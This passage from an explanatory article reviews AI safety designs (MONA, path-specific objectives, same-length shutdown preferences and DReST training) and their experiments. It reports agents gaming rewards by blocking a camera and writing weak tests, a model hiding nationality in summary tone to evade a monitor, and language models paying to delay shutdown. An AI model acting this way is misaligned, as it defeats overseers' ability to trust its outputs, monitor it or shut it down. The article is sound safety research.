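where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer sees the point of each step. But it gains nothing from a step that prepares a later trick, unless the overseer happens to approve of the step. In terms of causal influence diagrams, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has one to influence the overseer's judgement.

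The simplest of three test environments is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the task ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so an agent trained one step at a time, with approval based on a well-behaved policy, pushed in only one box, as intended.

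The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. It got a reward for writing correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

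In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so a model could score higher by using nationality. A monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training produced a model that encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, in one example making the same finances sound healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. Changing only the nationality changed this model's decisions. It barely changed the decisions of the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

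The overseer didn't have to detect either trick, since both training methods used the same rewards. But approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers instead based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals returned, because the copy responded to them. A prediction market could cause the same problem if traders noticed the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

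MONA doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers. It also removes only the incentive to cheat that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that already tends to cheat may still do so.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that people can't recognise as good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance. They argue that a strange winning move in Go really is good because the reward is perfectly specified, but when a reward may be wrong, a strange strategy with a high score may only be exploiting the error. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because those systems could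 do only limited harm. That reason is weaker for agents that can break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### Effects that don't count

A designer may want an agent to plan ahead without using certain things as a means to its goal. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way. The agent can push this person into a river without losing any reward and then take the short path, and an ordinary reward maximiser does this.

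Here a penalty of 11 for pushing would be enough. But it is much harder to choose a penalty for influencing someone's political beliefs, because designers would have to decide which beliefs are desirable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their solution is to remove the agent's incentive to control it. Write $Z_a$ for the delicate part as it develops after action $a$, and $\bar{a}$ for some default action. The agent then maximises

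$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad U(a, Z_a).$$

The agent evaluates each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would under the default. In the example, the default leaves the person on the path, so pushing them and taking the short path counts for 0, and the agent takes the long path for 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent's starting point has changed and it takes the short path. A penalty for side effects, by contrast, compares the world with a baseline and counts the change itself as bad. Current-RF optimization, the remedy for reward tampering in which an agent judges plans by its present reward function, is a special case of this method, with the reward function as the delicate part.

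To use this method, the designer must know a lot about what causes what. They must identify the delicate part, work out how it would develop under the default, and trace every route by which it affects reward. If the designer's model treats "the path is clear" as a fact that a push makes true, separate from the person's position, the agent gets credit for clearing the path and pushes the person after all.

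Experiments generally can't supply the missing knowledge, because the calculation combines the agent's push with a person who was not pushed, and no experiment contains both. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that estimating effects that extend over more than one step requires further assumptions, which are easiest to justify in a simulator. They also suggest simpler approximations, such as holding the delicate part at its current value.

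The main objection is that an agent with no reason to cause harm may also have no reason to avoid it. An agent that ignores the person's position when it scores its actions could still knock them into the river while running past. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it.

A simulation of a system that recommends articles shows the problem. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and an ordinary system gradually made their tastes more predictable. Path-specific versions slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reply that stability is plausible for some things, such as a reward program isolated from the rest of the system, or political beliefs that already withstand influence from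 many directions. They accept that stability is hard to prove.

### No preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley suggests training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a *trajectory* is the agent's whole course of action until shutdown. Such an agent prefers good work to bad work when both end at the same time, but has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

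This has to be a gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, and not indifference. An indifferent agent would prefer the late shutdown if that option's score rose even slightly, and might give something up to get it.

Thornley proves that preferences of this kind, together with other conditions, imply *neutrality*, meaning roughly that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shutdown times. The table shows a choice from one of the later experiments, in which a model must summarise a legal case and can spend some effort on delaying shutdown.

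| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.1 |
| Pay to delay | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score gives up 2 points in each column to get the delay. A neutral agent compares scores only within each column, so it does nothing, which scores higher in both (3 against 1 and 9 against 7).

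The proposal responds to theorems showing that agents with complete preferences often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind Thornley's version. One is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what is then likely to happen. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that objects to the interference itself, so leaving gaps in an agent's preferences may not be the only way to avoid this incentive.

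### Training agents to be neutral

Researchers train such agents in a series of identical rounds and reduce the reward for a trajectory length each time the agent repeats it. If each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9, a length the agent has already chosen three times gives only 73% as much reward as one it has never chosen. The reward also depends on the agent's score as a fraction of the best possible for that length, so longer trajectories don't earn more just because they allow more work. An agent that can't tell the rounds apart does best by choosing a length at random and then working as well as it can.

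In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. first tried this reward, called DReST, on simple agents that collected coins in small grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the work to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). In grids the agents had not seen before, ordinary agents always chose the same length, so their randomness score was 0. DReST agents scored about 0.75, where 1 means an even split between two lengths. They also collected 11% or 17% more of the coins available for the length they chose, depending on the learning algorithm. This may be because randomness kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

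*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported in an August version that training roughly halved the probability that a language model would influence its shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30 in one case. The researchers then found that the order of the options had partly caused these results, and repeated the experiments with larger models, random ordering and time to reason before answering. The table gives the new figures, from the October 7 update, for how often each model paid to delay shutdown in choices like the one about the legal case.

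| Model | No extra training | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% |

DReST reduced the rate for every model, although the training questions involved no probabilities. But all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two thirds or more of their answers, so none is close to neutral. The effect was larger in a second test, where delay raised the expected score only slightly and rates were 17 to 27 percentage points lower than after ordinary training. The researchers designed this test after noticing the pattern in the main one.

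Extra randomness alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because it would not push the rate below half, and Qwen3-14B paid in 44.6% of its answers on the small-gain test. The models also still chose to influence shutdown at least 94% of the time when doing so improved the work at one or both shutdown times and made neither worse. All these tests used written multiple-choice questions, so they don't show what an agent would do if it could actually interfere with its shutdown.

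### Could the gaps close?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that agents have an incentive to fill such gaps in their preferences. This directly threatens Thornley's proposal, because an agent that began to rank late shutdowns above early ones could have a reason to resist shutdown. Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* partly to answer this objection. The paper proves that an agent can keep its gaps without suffering sure losses.

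Training could close the gaps even if the agent has no reason to close them. In the October results, ordinary fine-tuning made all four language models choose less randomly between shutdown times. Qwen3-14B's randomness score fell from 0.231 to 0.031. This suggests that further training on ordinary tasks could undo an agent's neutrality, but the experiments didn't test this, because they compared separately trained models. Thornley hopes that neutrality will be easier to instil than good values, because trajectory length is easy to observe and so easy to reward accurately.

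An agent might also create other agents that lack the gap. According to a reply published with the October update, neutrality doesn't rule this out, but exact copies would be neutral too, and a neutral agent wouldn't go to extra trouble to avoid an early shutdown by hiding what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

### How the designs can fail

The four designs differ in what they require of the designer and in what happens if the omission is undone.

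| Design | What it leaves out | What the designer must know | If the omission is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain objective | a fixed value for each outcome | what people might want, and how their choices reveal it | a confident robot bypasses people who might err |
| One-step training | rewards after the present step | which steps are useful, judged in advance | multi-step tricks return |
| Path-specific objective | effects through delicate parts of the world | the causal structure and a suitable default | the agent uses those parts as a means |
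| Same-length preferences | comparisons between shutdown times | what counts as shutdown, and when it happens | the agent may pay to change when it is shut down |

A robot's uncertainty can disappear as it learns, even if its design stays the same. The other omissions are more likely to end through a developer's decision or mistake. Developers may be tempted to end them because these omissions lower the scores they usually measure. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, the path-specific agent got 1 instead of 10, and a neutral agent accepts an expected score of 5.1 when 5.5 is available. Someone who compares agents only by these scores will conclude that the safer design is worse.

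The designs can also be combined because they address different problems. One-step training, for example, doesn't make an agent accept shutdown, and same-length preferences don't stop it from cheating before shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* combines two of the ideas by treating shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, where the person's message to the machine includes an instruction about whether to shut down. The machine should obey that instruction without trying to prevent or cause it, and should otherwise keep working effectively.
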